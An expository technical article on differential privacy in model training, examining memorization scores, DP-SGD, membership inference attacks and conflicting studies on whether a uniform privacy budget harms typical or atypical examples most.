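# Which training examples a uniform differential privacy budget harms, and methods that vary protection by example

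## Differential privacy, memorization and the uniform budget

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record in a dataset changes the probability of any result of a computation only by a bounded amount. Developers use it when they train machine-learning models on sensitive data such as medical scans or private messages, so that the finished model reveals little about any single person. They usually choose one bound, the privacy budget, for the whole training set and accept a less accurate model in return. Which examples does this loss of accuracy affect most when all of them get the same guarantee?

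Studies disagree about which examples a uniform privacy budget harms most. *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) traced much of the lost accuracy to typical examples that the model had barely memorized, but *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found the largest losses among underrepresented groups.

### The guarantee and its budget

The formal definition compares two training sets that differ in a single example, which one set contains and the other lacks. Training involves chance, so each set yields a probability distribution over finished models. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard form: a training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of sets $d$ and $d'$ and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

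$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta.$$

The two sets can swap places, so the bound holds in both directions. The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), and a smaller value means stronger protection. The number $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Abadi and colleagues advise keeping $\delta$ below one divided by the number of training examples, because an algorithm that published one record at random from a set of $n$ would satisfy the inequality with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$.

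The inequality must hold for every pair of sets, so $\varepsilon$ limits the leakage from every example, including the most exposed one in the least favourable dataset. The budget is uniform because this limit is the same for all examples, although their actual leakage can vary below it. The limit also assumes a very strong attacker, who has the model's parameters, knows the training procedure and may even control the rest of the data.

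Typical values of the budget $\varepsilon$ run from 1 to 10. The guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) calls anything up to 1 a strong formal guarantee and anything up to 10 a reasonable one. The guarantee weakens quickly over that range because the factor by which one record can raise an outcome's probability grows exponentially with $\varepsilon$. Suppose an outcome would occur once in 10,000 training runs without a certain person's record. With the record included, a budget of 1 lets its probability rise to about 2.7 in 10,000, while a budget of 8 lets it rise to nearly 3,000 in 10,000.

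The usual training algorithm protects examples better than the worst-case inequality guarantees, so a budget of 8 is not as weak as the inequality makes it look. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) translates the budget into the side knowledge an attacker would need. At $\varepsilon = 8$, an attacker trying to identify which of several equally likely people was in the training data cannot expect to succeed more than half the time unless other sources have already narrowed the field to fewer than 18. With the inequality alone, guaranteeing the same limit would require a field of thousands.

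Differential privacy lowers accuracy far more when a network is trained from scratch than when it has already learned from public data. Berrada and colleagues took a network trained on public images and trained it further on chest X-rays. Its area under the ROC curve, where 50% is chance, was 89.97% without privacy, 89.24% at a budget of 8 and 86.34% at a budget of 1. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) reproduces earlier results of 81.4% accuracy at a budget of 8 and 56.8% at a budget of 1.

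### One step of DP-SGD

All of these figures come from differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which uses gradients, as ordinary training does. An example's gradient is a vector with one entry per model weight. It points in the direction that would increase the model's error on that example fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. One step of DP-SGD, in the version of Abadi and colleagues, goes as follows.

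1. Draw a random batch, picking each training example independently with the same small probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example $i$ in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: replace $g_i$ with $g_i / \max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)$, where $\lVert g_i \rVert$ is its length (its norm) and $C$ is the clipping threshold.
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
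5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the weights a small distance against the result.

Suppose a batch holds two examples with gradient norms of 0.5 and 5, and the threshold is 1. The first norm is below the threshold, so that gradient is unchanged. Step 3 divides the second gradient by 5, which preserves its direction but reduces its norm to 1. The second gradient was ten times as long as the first before clipping and is twice as long afterwards. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. This would be the same if both gradients had norm 0.5, if both had norm 5, or if the batch were empty. The noise has to hide the largest contribution that any example could make, so its scale depends on the threshold and the multiplier, not on which examples were sampled.

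The total noise grows with the number of weights because noise is added to every coordinate of the gradient. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a network with 11 million weights for photographs of faces. At that size, noise with a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate forms a vector about 3,300 long, while each clipped gradient is at most 1 long. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and largely cancels out, while the parts of the gradients that many examples share keep adding up.

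Each step also uses up some of the budget. Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant to track the total. For a run of 10,000 steps in which each example has a 1% chance of entering each batch, with a noise multiplier of 4 and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the method bounds the total budget at about 1.26. The best earlier general theorem gave 9.34 for the same run. The model leaks the same amount in both cases, but the moments accountant gives a tighter bound.

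Berrada and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the budget grows with the batch size and with the square root of the number of steps, and shrinks as the noise multiplier and the training set grow. None of these quantities is specific to any one example, and standard DP-SGD has no setting for giving one example more protection than another.

### Memorization and the long tail

Examples do differ, however, in how much a model depends on having seen them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the first formal measure of this. For a training algorithm $A$, a training set $S$ and its $i$-th example, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorization score is

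$$\mathrm{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i].$$

The first term is the chance that a model $h$ trained on the full set gives the example its recorded label. The second is the same chance for a model trained without that example. If models give a photograph its recorded label 95% of the time when trained on it and 20% of the time when trained without it, the photograph's score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

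A typical example resembles many others, so a model can learn its label from the rest of the data, and its memorization score is near zero. An atypical example has few or no close relatives, and a model tends to get it right only by memorizing it. An example that models get wrong with or without training on it also scores zero. This rarely matters for ordinary networks, which fit nearly all of their training data, but privately trained networks fit much less, which is a reason to compute the scores on models trained without privacy.

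Computing the formula directly would require retraining the model many times for each example, or millions of runs for a set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang avoided this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) by training 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. For each photograph, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. Of the 50,000 training photographs, 18,099 had memorization scores above 0.25, so memorization is common on this benchmark.

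Feldman argues that models memorize so much because natural data have a long tail. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations (a species, an angle, a kind of light), a few common and most rare. A training set will contain exactly one example from many of the rare ones. Memorizing that example helps on future cases of the same kind if the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of the data distribution, where $n$ is the size of the training set, but gains almost nothing if the subpopulation is far rarer. An algorithm cannot distinguish these cases from one example, so the best policy is to memorize in both. In a numerical case with 50,000 samples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind, and an algorithm that fails to fit them loses roughly 7 percentage points of accuracy.

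Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by looking for pairs in which one memorized training image noticeably raised accuracy on one test image. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100. Retraining without the training images in those pairs cut overall test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%, and accuracy on the paired test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Some of the pairs are near-duplicates that result from how the benchmark was assembled, which makes the evidence for the theory look somewhat stronger than it is. But near-duplicates dominate only among the pairs with the very strongest influence, and more than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence.

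Differential privacy directly limits the memorization score, because its definition covers the outcome that the model labels example $i$ correctly. If $p$ is the chance of a correct label when the model trains without the example, the chance when it trains with the example is at most $e^{\varepsilon}p + \delta$. At a budget of 1, an example with $p = 0.1$ can reach a chance of at most about 0.27, so its score is at most about 0.17. At a budget of 8, the limit is practically 1, and the inequality no longer rules out memorizing the example. Typical examples face no such restriction at any budget, because their $p$ is already close to 1. If private training lowers accuracy on typical examples, the cause is the clipping and noise that DP-SGD uses to achieve the guarantee, since the guarantee itself would permit perfect accuracy on them.

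### Atypical examples, wrong labels and minority groups

A high memorization score does not reliably indicate that an example is rare and valuable, or that it comes from a person in a small group.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, illustrate the first problem with two photographs labelled "lobster". One shows a real lobster against a distracting background, and the other shows a mislabelled crab. A model that has not trained on them will tend to miss the recorded label of either, while a model that has memorized them will produce it, so both photographs get high memorization scores. The survey *SoK* (2023) makes the same point about the whole tail: the score alone cannot separate useful examples from mislabelled ones, which can be told apart only by whether learning them improves predictions on other cases. The distinction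 matters when counting who is harmed by private training, because preventing a model from learning that the crab is a lobster lowers accuracy on the training set but leaves nobody worse off.

Atypicality describes how an example relates to the rest of the data, while group membership describes whom or what it represents. A small group whose members look alike, and unlike everyone else, can be easy to learn. In the wildlife photographs that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used, reptiles were a relatively small class, yet the private model did well on them. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that on two census datasets, Adult and Dutch, the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy than the larger one. Large groups also have atypical members. The lobster in the clutter, for example, belongs to a class with as many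 training images as any other in CIFAR-100. Members of small groups are still more likely to be atypical, because they have fewer potential look-alikes in the data.

### Membership inference and how to score it

The budget sets an upper limit on how much a model can leak. Researchers attack models to see how much they leak in practice. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has access to a model and an example, and guesses whether the example was in the training set. If the training set consists of one hospital's cancer patients, correctly guessing that a person's record was in it reveals their diagnosis.

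For years researchers scored these attacks by their average accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members, which is misleading. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows why with two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Their average accuracy is the same, but the first is a serious breach for the people it exposes and the second is useless.

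The problem also arises with real attacks. A simple and popular one labels an example a member whenever the model's error on it is low. On a CIFAR-10 network, this attack was about 60% accurate, but among the 1% of examples it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were. Carlini and colleagues therefore measure the share of members an attack identifies (the true positive rate) when it mislabels very few non-members, for instance one in a thousand (a false positive rate of 0.1%).

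The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) runs a separate statistical test for each example. The attacker trains a few hundred "shadow" models on random subsets of similar data, half of which include the target example. For each model, the attacker records the confidence it assigns to the example's correct label, rescaled so that the values roughly follow a bell curve. This gives two curves, one for models trained with the example and one for models trained without it. The attacker then queries the model under attack and calculates how much more likely its confidence is under the first curve than under the second.

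LiRA makes the same comparison as the memorization score, but uses the model's confidence instead of whether its answer is right. The curves for a memorized example lie far apart, while those for a typical example nearly coincide, so the attacker can learn little from them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members in a CIFAR-10 network and 27.6% in a CIFAR-100 network; the simple attack found none in either. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes LiRA as still widely regarded as the best membership inference attack at extremely low false positive rates among those that see only a model's outputs.

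Differential privacy limits the true positive rate of every such attack, including attacks not yet invented. According to *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026), when $\delta = 0$ and the false positive rate is $\alpha$, the true positive rate is at most the smaller of $e^{\varepsilon}\alpha$ and $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \alpha)$. Gomez and colleagues show that the limit for DP-SGD is often much lower, because its noise closely follows a Gaussian pattern that a single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describes poorly. The table shows the limits from both approaches for $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 8$, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

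| Budget | False positive rate | Highest true positive rate, from the budget alone | Highest true positive rate, with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 1% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 27% | 16% |
| 8 | 0.1% | above 99.9% | 7.8% |
| 8 | 1% | above 99.9% | 26% |
| 8 | 10% | above 99.9% | 65% |

At a budget of 1, even a perfect attacker does little better than chance. At a budget of 8, the Gaussian ceiling at the strictest setting is 7.8%, which happens to be close to the 8.4% that LiRA achieved against a CIFAR-10 network with no protection. The budget still protects the most exposed examples, because the ceiling holds for every example, whereas LiRA's figure is an average over all of them. In the unprotected network that Luo and Li attacked, leakage rose with the memorization score. The ceiling therefore mainly protects atypical examples, while typical ones,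 which LiRA could hardly detect even without protection, go through the same clipping and noise for much less benefit.

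## Experiments that rank examples by how typical they are

Luo and Li tested whether the examples with the least to gain from private training also lose the most accuracy. They sorted the photographs in CIFAR-100 by memorization score and compared the accuracy of networks trained with and without DP-SGD at each score level. The visible losses in accuracy were mostly among photographs with low scores. Two other teams ranked examples by different measures and concluded that private training fails mainly on unusual ones. The three teams also differed in the accuracy they measured and the noise they added, so their results conflict less directly than their conclusions suggest.

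### Estimating the memorization scores

Luo and Li used the scores that Feldman and Zhang had estimated from their 4,000 networks. Each photograph was in the training data of about 2,800 of these networks and absent from the other 1,200 or so, and its score compares the two groups. A few thousand training runs are enough because every network provides evidence about all 50,000 photographs. The error bound that Feldman and Zhang prove limits the root-mean-square error of a score to at most about 0.035.

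The estimate differs slightly from the formal definition because it measures how much a network depends on a photograph when 30% of the data is missing. If a photograph closely resembles only one other in CIFAR-100, that other photograph is missing from three in ten subsets, which can raise the first photograph's score. The networks were also slightly less accurate than those trained on the full set, with a test accuracy of 72.3% compared with about 76%.

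The type of network matters less. Feldman and Zhang repeated the estimates with three other architectures and found that all of them memorized largely the same photographs. The biggest differences were between networks of unequal accuracy. Luo and Li used ResNet-50, the same architecture as the original estimates, but their private network was much less accurate than the networks used to estimate the scores, and it may have depended far less on having seen any given photograph.

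Computing memorization scores for a new dataset takes thousands of training runs, unless a faster method can replace them. Feldman and Zhang tried training one network on all the photographs and then retraining only its last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster. This method found only 38 photographs with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full method, because most of the memorization had already happened in the earlier layers, which were trained on every photograph.

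### Accuracy and leakage at each score

Luo and Li trained the private network with Opacus, a software library for DP-SGD, using a noise multiplier of 0.05 and a clipping threshold of 10. Their attack experiments follow the design of LiRA, with 128 networks for each training method. Each network trained on about 30,000 photographs, with every photograph in the training data of 64 of the 128 networks.

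Luo and Li then binned the photographs by score. Most scores are concentrated at 0, so they gave those photographs a separate bin and divided the range from 0 to 1 into 21 bins of equal width for the rest. In each bin, they compared the private network with the ordinary one on accuracy and on leakage, measured as LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Overall accuracy fell from 70.14% with ordinary training to 54.13% with DP-SGD, and the gap was most noticeable in the low-score bins. DP-SGD reduced leakage in every bin, including the high-score bins where the ordinary network leaked most. Luo and Li concluded that a uniform budget sacrifices much of the network's accuracy to protect photographs that were at little risk. They proposed DeMem, a training penalty that targets high-risk examples instead.

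Their conclusion combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that low-score photographs account for much of the total loss. This would be true even if every bin lost the same number of percentage points, because low scores are common. By Feldman and Zhang's count, about 64% of the photographs score 0.25 or less. The second claim is that a typical photograph loses more than an atypical one, which requires a larger drop within the low-score bins. Luo and Li describe this pattern in their chart.

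The accuracy in the chart is labeled test accuracy. But the published scores cover only the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-100's official training set, so the accuracy for each photograph presumably comes from networks trained without it. If so, the chart shows held-out accuracy, not how well the private network fits the examples it trained on.

### Almost no formal guarantee

Luo and Li report no privacy budget, and the noise in their experiment was too weak to give a meaningful one. Consider a single step of DP-SGD that uses the whole dataset. Adding one photograph can move the sum of the clipped gradients by up to the clipping threshold, $C$, while the noise has a standard deviation of only $0.05C$. The worst-case attacker therefore has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres are

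$$\mu = \frac{C}{0.05\,C} = 20$$

standard deviations apart. The number $\mu$ is the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, and at 20 the attacker makes practically no mistakes. In terms of the usual budget, this one step would cost an $\varepsilon$ of about 284 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. For comparison, an entire training run with a budget of 8 corresponds to a separation of about 1.7.

In practice, DP-SGD draws random batches, which protects a given photograph in any one step because it is usually absent. But a photograph enters a batch about once per pass through the data, and each time the noise is too small to hide it from the worst-case attacker. The lower leakage that Luo and Li measured is a real improvement against LiRA, which sees only the finished model's outputs, but it gives almost no assurance against a stronger attack.

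The noise could still greatly reduce accuracy. At these settings it has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every coordinate, and ResNet-50 has roughly 24 million weights, so the noise vector has a length of about 2,400, while a single clipped gradient has a length of at most 10. A developer who trained this way would lose 16 percentage points of accuracy and get hardly any privacy guarantee, so the experiment is a poor guide to what happens at budgets people use.

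The binned comparison also covers only one noise level, one clipping threshold and one dataset, so it cannot show whether the losses shift towards atypical photographs as the guarantee becomes stronger. There is good reason to expect this shift, because a budget of 1 prevents any memorization score from exceeding about 0.46. Training accuracy would then have to fall on photographs that an ordinary network gets right only by memorizing them. The noise in Luo and Li's experiment imposed no such limit.

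### An inconsistency in the DeMem study

Luo and Li are inconsistent about which photographs lose accuracy. In section 3.2, they attribute a significant portion of the loss to photographs with lower memorization scores. At the start of section 3.3, they say the drop "mainly stems from samples with memorization scores above zero" and describe those samples as posing higher privacy risks. In their conclusion, they again point to low-risk samples.

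Both statements could be true if the loss is concentrated just above zero, where scores are low but positive. The most typical photographs, the large group scoring exactly 0, would then be relatively unharmed, and the finding would apply to mildly unusual photographs. It would then give less support to the idea that private training sacrifices the most ordinary examples.

The study also gives two different CIFAR-100 accuracies for a network that combines DP-SGD with adversarial training (training on images altered to mislead the network), 20.35% in the abstract and 31.27% in the results table. This discrepancy does not affect the binned measurement, but it is a reason to want independent replication before relying on the details.

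A few months later, the same two researchers took a different position in the survey by Li and colleagues, warning that privacy mechanisms that stop a model from memorizing noisy labels also discard atypical examples that matter for fairness. They also describe a mathematical link between memorization and the curvature of a model's error, and infer from it that private training disproportionately "forgets" memorized examples. Feldman and Zhang had similarly concluded from the scores that limiting memorization should harm underrepresented subpopulations most.

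### Ranking examples by the budget at which they fail

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot used private training to rank examples in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019), two years before LiRA. They trained a series of networks with DP-SGD at smaller and smaller budgets. An example's score is the smallest budget at which a network classifies it correctly, provided that 90% of the networks with larger budgets do so too. For example, if the networks with budgets of 8, 4 and 2 all classify a handwritten digit correctly and those with budgets of 1 and below do not, the digit's score is 2. The 90% rule prevents a chance correct classification at a very small budget from setting the score.

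The premise is that outliers fail first. Clipping and noise obscure the details of individual examples, while the signal that many examples share survives. The ranking cannot test this premise on its own, because it defines an outlier as an example that private networks stop recognizing early. The useful evidence comes from comparing it with rankings that have nothing to do with privacy. Carlini and colleagues computed four:

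- the smallest change to an image that makes a network classify it differently
- how much a network's output for an example changes after further training on other data
- how closely a group of different networks agree about the example
- how confident those networks are on average

Carlini and colleagues found the five rankings highly correlated across MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The examples that private networks lose first are therefore largely the same ones that look unusual by other standards. The match is not perfect, and neither of the two pairs the researchers single out as closest includes the private ranking. Agreement and confidence were the closest pair, as expected of such similar quantities. On the three smaller datasets, the distance to a different classification was also very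 strongly correlated with the effect of further training.

They also compared the rankings with human judgement. They recruited 400 people online and showed them grids of nine images, each grid drawn from one class. Participants picked either the best or the worst example of the class, and together they assessed more than 100,000 images. For all five rankings, people mostly chose poorly represented images as the worst and better represented ones as the best. On MNIST, for example, 25% of the choices for worst digit were in the bottom tenth of the ranking by smallest change, compared with the 10% expected from random choices.

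People agree much more about which examples are bad than about which are good. When 50 people looked at identical grids, agreement was 80% on the worst image and 27% on the best, compared with 11% for random choice. The human check is therefore stronger evidence that the rankings can identify outliers than that they can identify the most typical examples.

### Rare digits and misleading shirts

Examples on which the rankings disagree give more direct evidence about who is harmed. Carlini and colleagues looked for MNIST digits that ranked in the bottom quarter by private training but in the top half by the other measures. Among the 1s, this search found every one with serifs in the training set. Private networks tend to misclassify these digits, although ordinary networks handle them well, because too few people in the dataset write a 1 that way for a network to learn the pattern despite the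 noise added in private training. The digits are correctly labeled, so private training is clearly failing on a valid but uncommon kind of example.

A different search found examples where failure does much less harm. In Fashion-MNIST, some images labelled "shirt" look like dresses or shorts. Ordinary networks, unlike private ones, classify these images as shirts with high confidence, which they can do only by memorizing them as exceptions. Carlini and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the 5,000 most outlying training images in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are exceptions of this kind, many of them ambiguous or mislabelled.

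They also argue that missing even valid rare cases can be desirable, since those are the hardest to keep private, and that lower overall accuracy does not necessarily make the private model worse. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain which examples account for the lost accuracy. It is less convincing as a defence of the model, because the model still works less well for a person who writes a 1 with serifs.

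The ranking is also limited as a comparison with Luo and Li's result because it gives the order in which examples fail as the budget shrinks, but not how much of the total loss comes from each part of that order. Outliers could fail first at every budget while typical examples, which are far more numerous, still account for a large share of the mistakes at the smallest budgets.

### Long-tailed images at a budget of 8

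Zhang, Xie and colleagues ran a more recent experiment with a stated privacy budget, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026). Their ranking of examples does not depend on private training or any trained network. They trained LeNet, a small early image network, on MNIST and a newer architecture called SmoothNets on CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon = 8$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a clipping threshold of 1, 20 passes through the data and batches of 256.

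They ranked test images by an influence score, which measures how much an image adds to the variety within its class. For an image $x$ with label $y$, and the set $S_y$ of all test images with that label, the score is

$$I(x, y) = \lVert \hat{\Sigma}(S_y) \rVert_F^2 - \lVert \hat{\Sigma}(S_y \setminus \{(x,y)\}) \rVert_F^2.$$

Here $\hat{\Sigma}$ is the estimated covariance matrix of the images, which records how their features vary together, and the squared norm is the sum of the squares of its entries. An image's score is how much this sum falls when that image is removed. Suppose a class contained four single-pixel images with brightness 0, 0, 0 and 4. The variance is 3 and its square is 9. Removing the bright image reduces the variance to 0, so that image scores 9. Removing one of the dark images raises the variance to about 3.6, whose square is about 12.6, so each dark image scores about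 −3.6.

Zhang and colleagues treated the images with the highest scores as the long tail and compared them with the lowest-scoring images. Accuracy was nearly the same across all the subsets without privacy, so the gap that appeared with privacy cannot be explained by an earlier difference in difficulty. With privacy, accuracy was much lower on the high-scoring images than on the low-scoring ones.

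Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks memorize the unusual patterns in these images' counterparts in the training set, and that DP-SGD prevents this. Their experiment on real images does not test that explanation directly. The influence score describes only the images, and a high score could reflect an unusual amount of contrast as easily as membership of a rare subpopulation. They use the score as a stand-in because real photographs do not fit the simplified data model of their theorems.

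Memorization is a particularly uncertain explanation for MNIST. Feldman and Zhang found that few MNIST digits have high memorization scores, and they included the dataset mainly to show how small a role memorization plays when a class has many examples and little variety. An ordinary network may learn the high-influence digits from features they share with other digits, rather than by memorizing them. If so, the private network does worse on these unusual digits because its noisier training makes it learn the shared features less well.

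### Differences between the three designs

| Study | How it ranks examples | Accuracy it compares | Privacy setting | Examples that fare worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Li | Memorization scores from ordinary networks | Test accuracy in 22 bins | Noise multiplier 0.05, threshold 10, no stated budget | Those with low scores |
| Carlini and colleagues | Smallest budget at which private networks reliably get an example right | Whether each training or test example is classified correctly | A series of shrinking budgets | Mostly those that are outliers by other measures |
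| Zhang and colleagues | Contribution to the variety within a class | Accuracy on test images | Budget 8, threshold 1 | Those that add the most variety |

The noise multiplier in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was roughly 0.5 to 0.6, estimated from the batch size and number of passes. That is at least ten times the value Luo and Li used. The noise in each coordinate was about the same in both experiments, because the multiplier is applied to a threshold that was 1 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and 10 in Luo and Li's. But the higher threshold let a single example contribute up to ten times as much relative to that noise. An atypical photograph with a large gradient could therefore still strongly affect Luo and Li's network, which may partly explain why the losses they saw were not concentrated among atypical photographs.

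The rankings also select different images. Ordinary networks classify high-influence images about as well as any others, even without training on them, but they tend to misclassify images with high memorization scores unless they trained on them. The two groups may overlap very little, so there can be a large loss in the first and a small loss in the second. None of the three studies ranked examples by memorization score and then trained at a budget between 1 and 10, which would most directly test whether Luo and Li's pattern holds under a real guarantee.

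The result of even that experiment would depend on which accuracy the researchers reported. If they used held-out accuracy, as Luo and Li appear to have done, the photographs with scores near 1 could show almost no drop, because ordinary networks that have not trained on them already misclassify almost all of them.

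## How the accuracy measure decides which examples appear harmed

The examples that lose the most training accuracy under private training can be the ones that lose the least held-out accuracy, even for the same networks. An example's memorization score is its training accuracy minus its held-out accuracy, so an example with a high score has a lot of training accuracy to lose and almost no held-out accuracy.

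### The accuracy identity

The memorization score $m$ is an example's training accuracy minus its accuracy when it is held out of the training data, so

$$a_{\text{train}} = a_{\text{held}} + m.$$

Feldman gives the same relation in terms of errors and also shows that the average memorization score over a dataset equals the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. If a network fits all of its training data and gets 70% of new cases right, its average score must be about 0.3.

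Training accuracy cannot exceed 1, so held-out accuracy on an example with score $m$ is at most $1 - m$. If a photograph has a score of 0.9, networks that have not trained on it classify it correctly at most 10% of the time. Ordinary networks fit nearly everything they train on, so held-out accuracy is usually close to this limit. Feldman and Zhang note that it typically equals one minus their estimate of the score.

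The effect of private training follows by subtraction. With primes marking the private network,

$$a_{\text{train}} - a'_{\text{train}} = (a_{\text{held}} - a'_{\text{held}}) + (m - m').$$

The drop in training accuracy is the drop in held-out accuracy plus the memorization that private training removes. A typical example has almost no memorization to remove, so its two drops are nearly the same. For the photograph with a score of 0.9, held-out accuracy can fall by at most 10 points, while training accuracy can fall by 90 points even if held-out accuracy does not change.

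### How much memorization a budget allows

The definition of differential privacy limits the private score $m'$. Take a budget $\varepsilon$ with $\delta = 0$, and let $p$ be an example's held-out accuracy and $q$ its training accuracy under private training. Applying the definition to correct answers gives $q \le e^{\varepsilon} p$. Applying it to wrong answers, with the two training sets swapped, gives $1 - p \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - q)$. The gap $q - p$ is largest when both limits hold with equality, which happens at $p = 1/(e^{\varepsilon} + 1)$ and $q = e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon} + 1)$. The score is therefore at most

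$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

At a budget of 1, for instance, accuracy on an example can rise from 27% when it is held out to 73% when it is in the training set, a score of 0.46. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves the same limit for a close variant of the score, in which a fresh example replaces the removed one. It also shows that some private algorithms reach this limit, so no tighter one can be proved from $\varepsilon$ alone. Feldman's earlier limit of $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta$ is much looser and already exceeds 1 at a budget of 0.7.

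DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, and its full guarantee is stronger than its stated budget alone implies. For Gaussian differential privacy with separation $\mu$, Che and colleagues give a limit of $2\Phi(\mu/2) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table applies both formulas, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ for the Gaussian one.

| Budget | Highest score, from the budget alone | Highest score, with Gaussian noise |
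|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.60 |

At a budget of 1, the guarantee forces a large loss of memorization under either calculation. At a budget of 8, the stated budget alone forces almost none, so any large loss must come from the clipping and noise. Part of that loss is unavoidable for DP-SGD, because its noise rules out memorization scores above about 0.60. The limit is tighter for examples that networks almost never get right without training on them. If privately trained networks get such an example right 1% of the time without training on it, they can get it right at most about 26% of the time after training on it. The same 26% limit applies to the true positive rate of an attack with a 1% false positive rate.

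Private training can also reduce memorization below what even the Gaussian limit allows. In *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024) measured how much private networks memorized the 500 CIFAR-100 photographs with the highest published memorization scores. They trained 40 networks at each of six budgets from 1 to 50, each on a random half of the 500 photographs and all the other photographs in the official training set. The average score rose with the budget but stayed significantly below the paper's theoretical limit, $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$. This limit is slightly looser than the Gaussian one, but the difference hardly matters at the larger budgets. At 50, the Gaussian limit is about 0.999.

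Ordinary networks almost always misclassify these 500 photographs unless they have trained on them. A low private score therefore suggests that the private networks misclassified many of them even after training on them, a large loss of training accuracy. The experiment did not include typical photographs, so it gives no comparison with them.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, 800 typical and 200 atypical. Suppose also that ordinary networks fit all of them, and that privately trained networks memorize none and so are equally accurate on training and held-out examples. The accuracies in the first and sixth rows are invented for illustration, and the other rows follow from them.

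| | 800 typical examples | 200 atypical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy, ordinary to private | 95% to 80% | 20% to 10% |
| Correct held-out answers lost | 120 | 20 |
| Share of the total held-out loss | 86% | 14% |
| Held-out loss per example | 15 points | 10 points |
| Held-out loss as a proportion | 16% | 50% |
| Training accuracy, ordinary to private | 100% to 80% | 100% to 10% |
| Training loss per example | 20 points | 90 points |
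| Share of the total training loss | 47% | 53% |

On held-out accuracy, typical examples account for most of the total loss and lose more points per example. But atypical examples lose half of their original accuracy, while typical ones lose about a sixth. On training accuracy, atypical examples lose both more points per example and a larger share of their original accuracy. They also account for more than half of the total loss, although they make up only a fifth of the data.

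Even switching from accuracy to error rate changes the proportional result. The held-out error rate for typical examples rises fourfold, from 5% to 20%, while the rate for atypical examples rises by only an eighth, from 80% to 90%. A claim that private training harms one kind of example "disproportionately" is therefore unclear unless the quantity being compared is specified.

The right quantity depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to recover lost accuracy needs the share of the total loss, because that shows where the mistakes are. Someone asking whether private training treats people unequally needs the loss per example, and should also check the proportional loss when the starting accuracies differ this much. Training accuracy matters directly if the model will later make decisions about the people in its training data, as a hospital's model might, but it overstates the harm when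 many labels are wrong, as with the crab labelled "lobster".

### Harm to future cases

Memorizing a rare training example mainly helps a network predict later cases of the same kind, and held-out accuracy on the example itself does not measure that benefit. Networks trained without the example usually get it wrong with or without privacy, so its held-out accuracy barely changes even when private training makes predictions on those later cases worse.

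Researchers can detect this loss only on separate test examples that resemble the memorized one. Common benchmarks contain few such examples. In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, whose accuracy depended noticeably on at least one memorized training image. Of these, 1,298 depended on only one.

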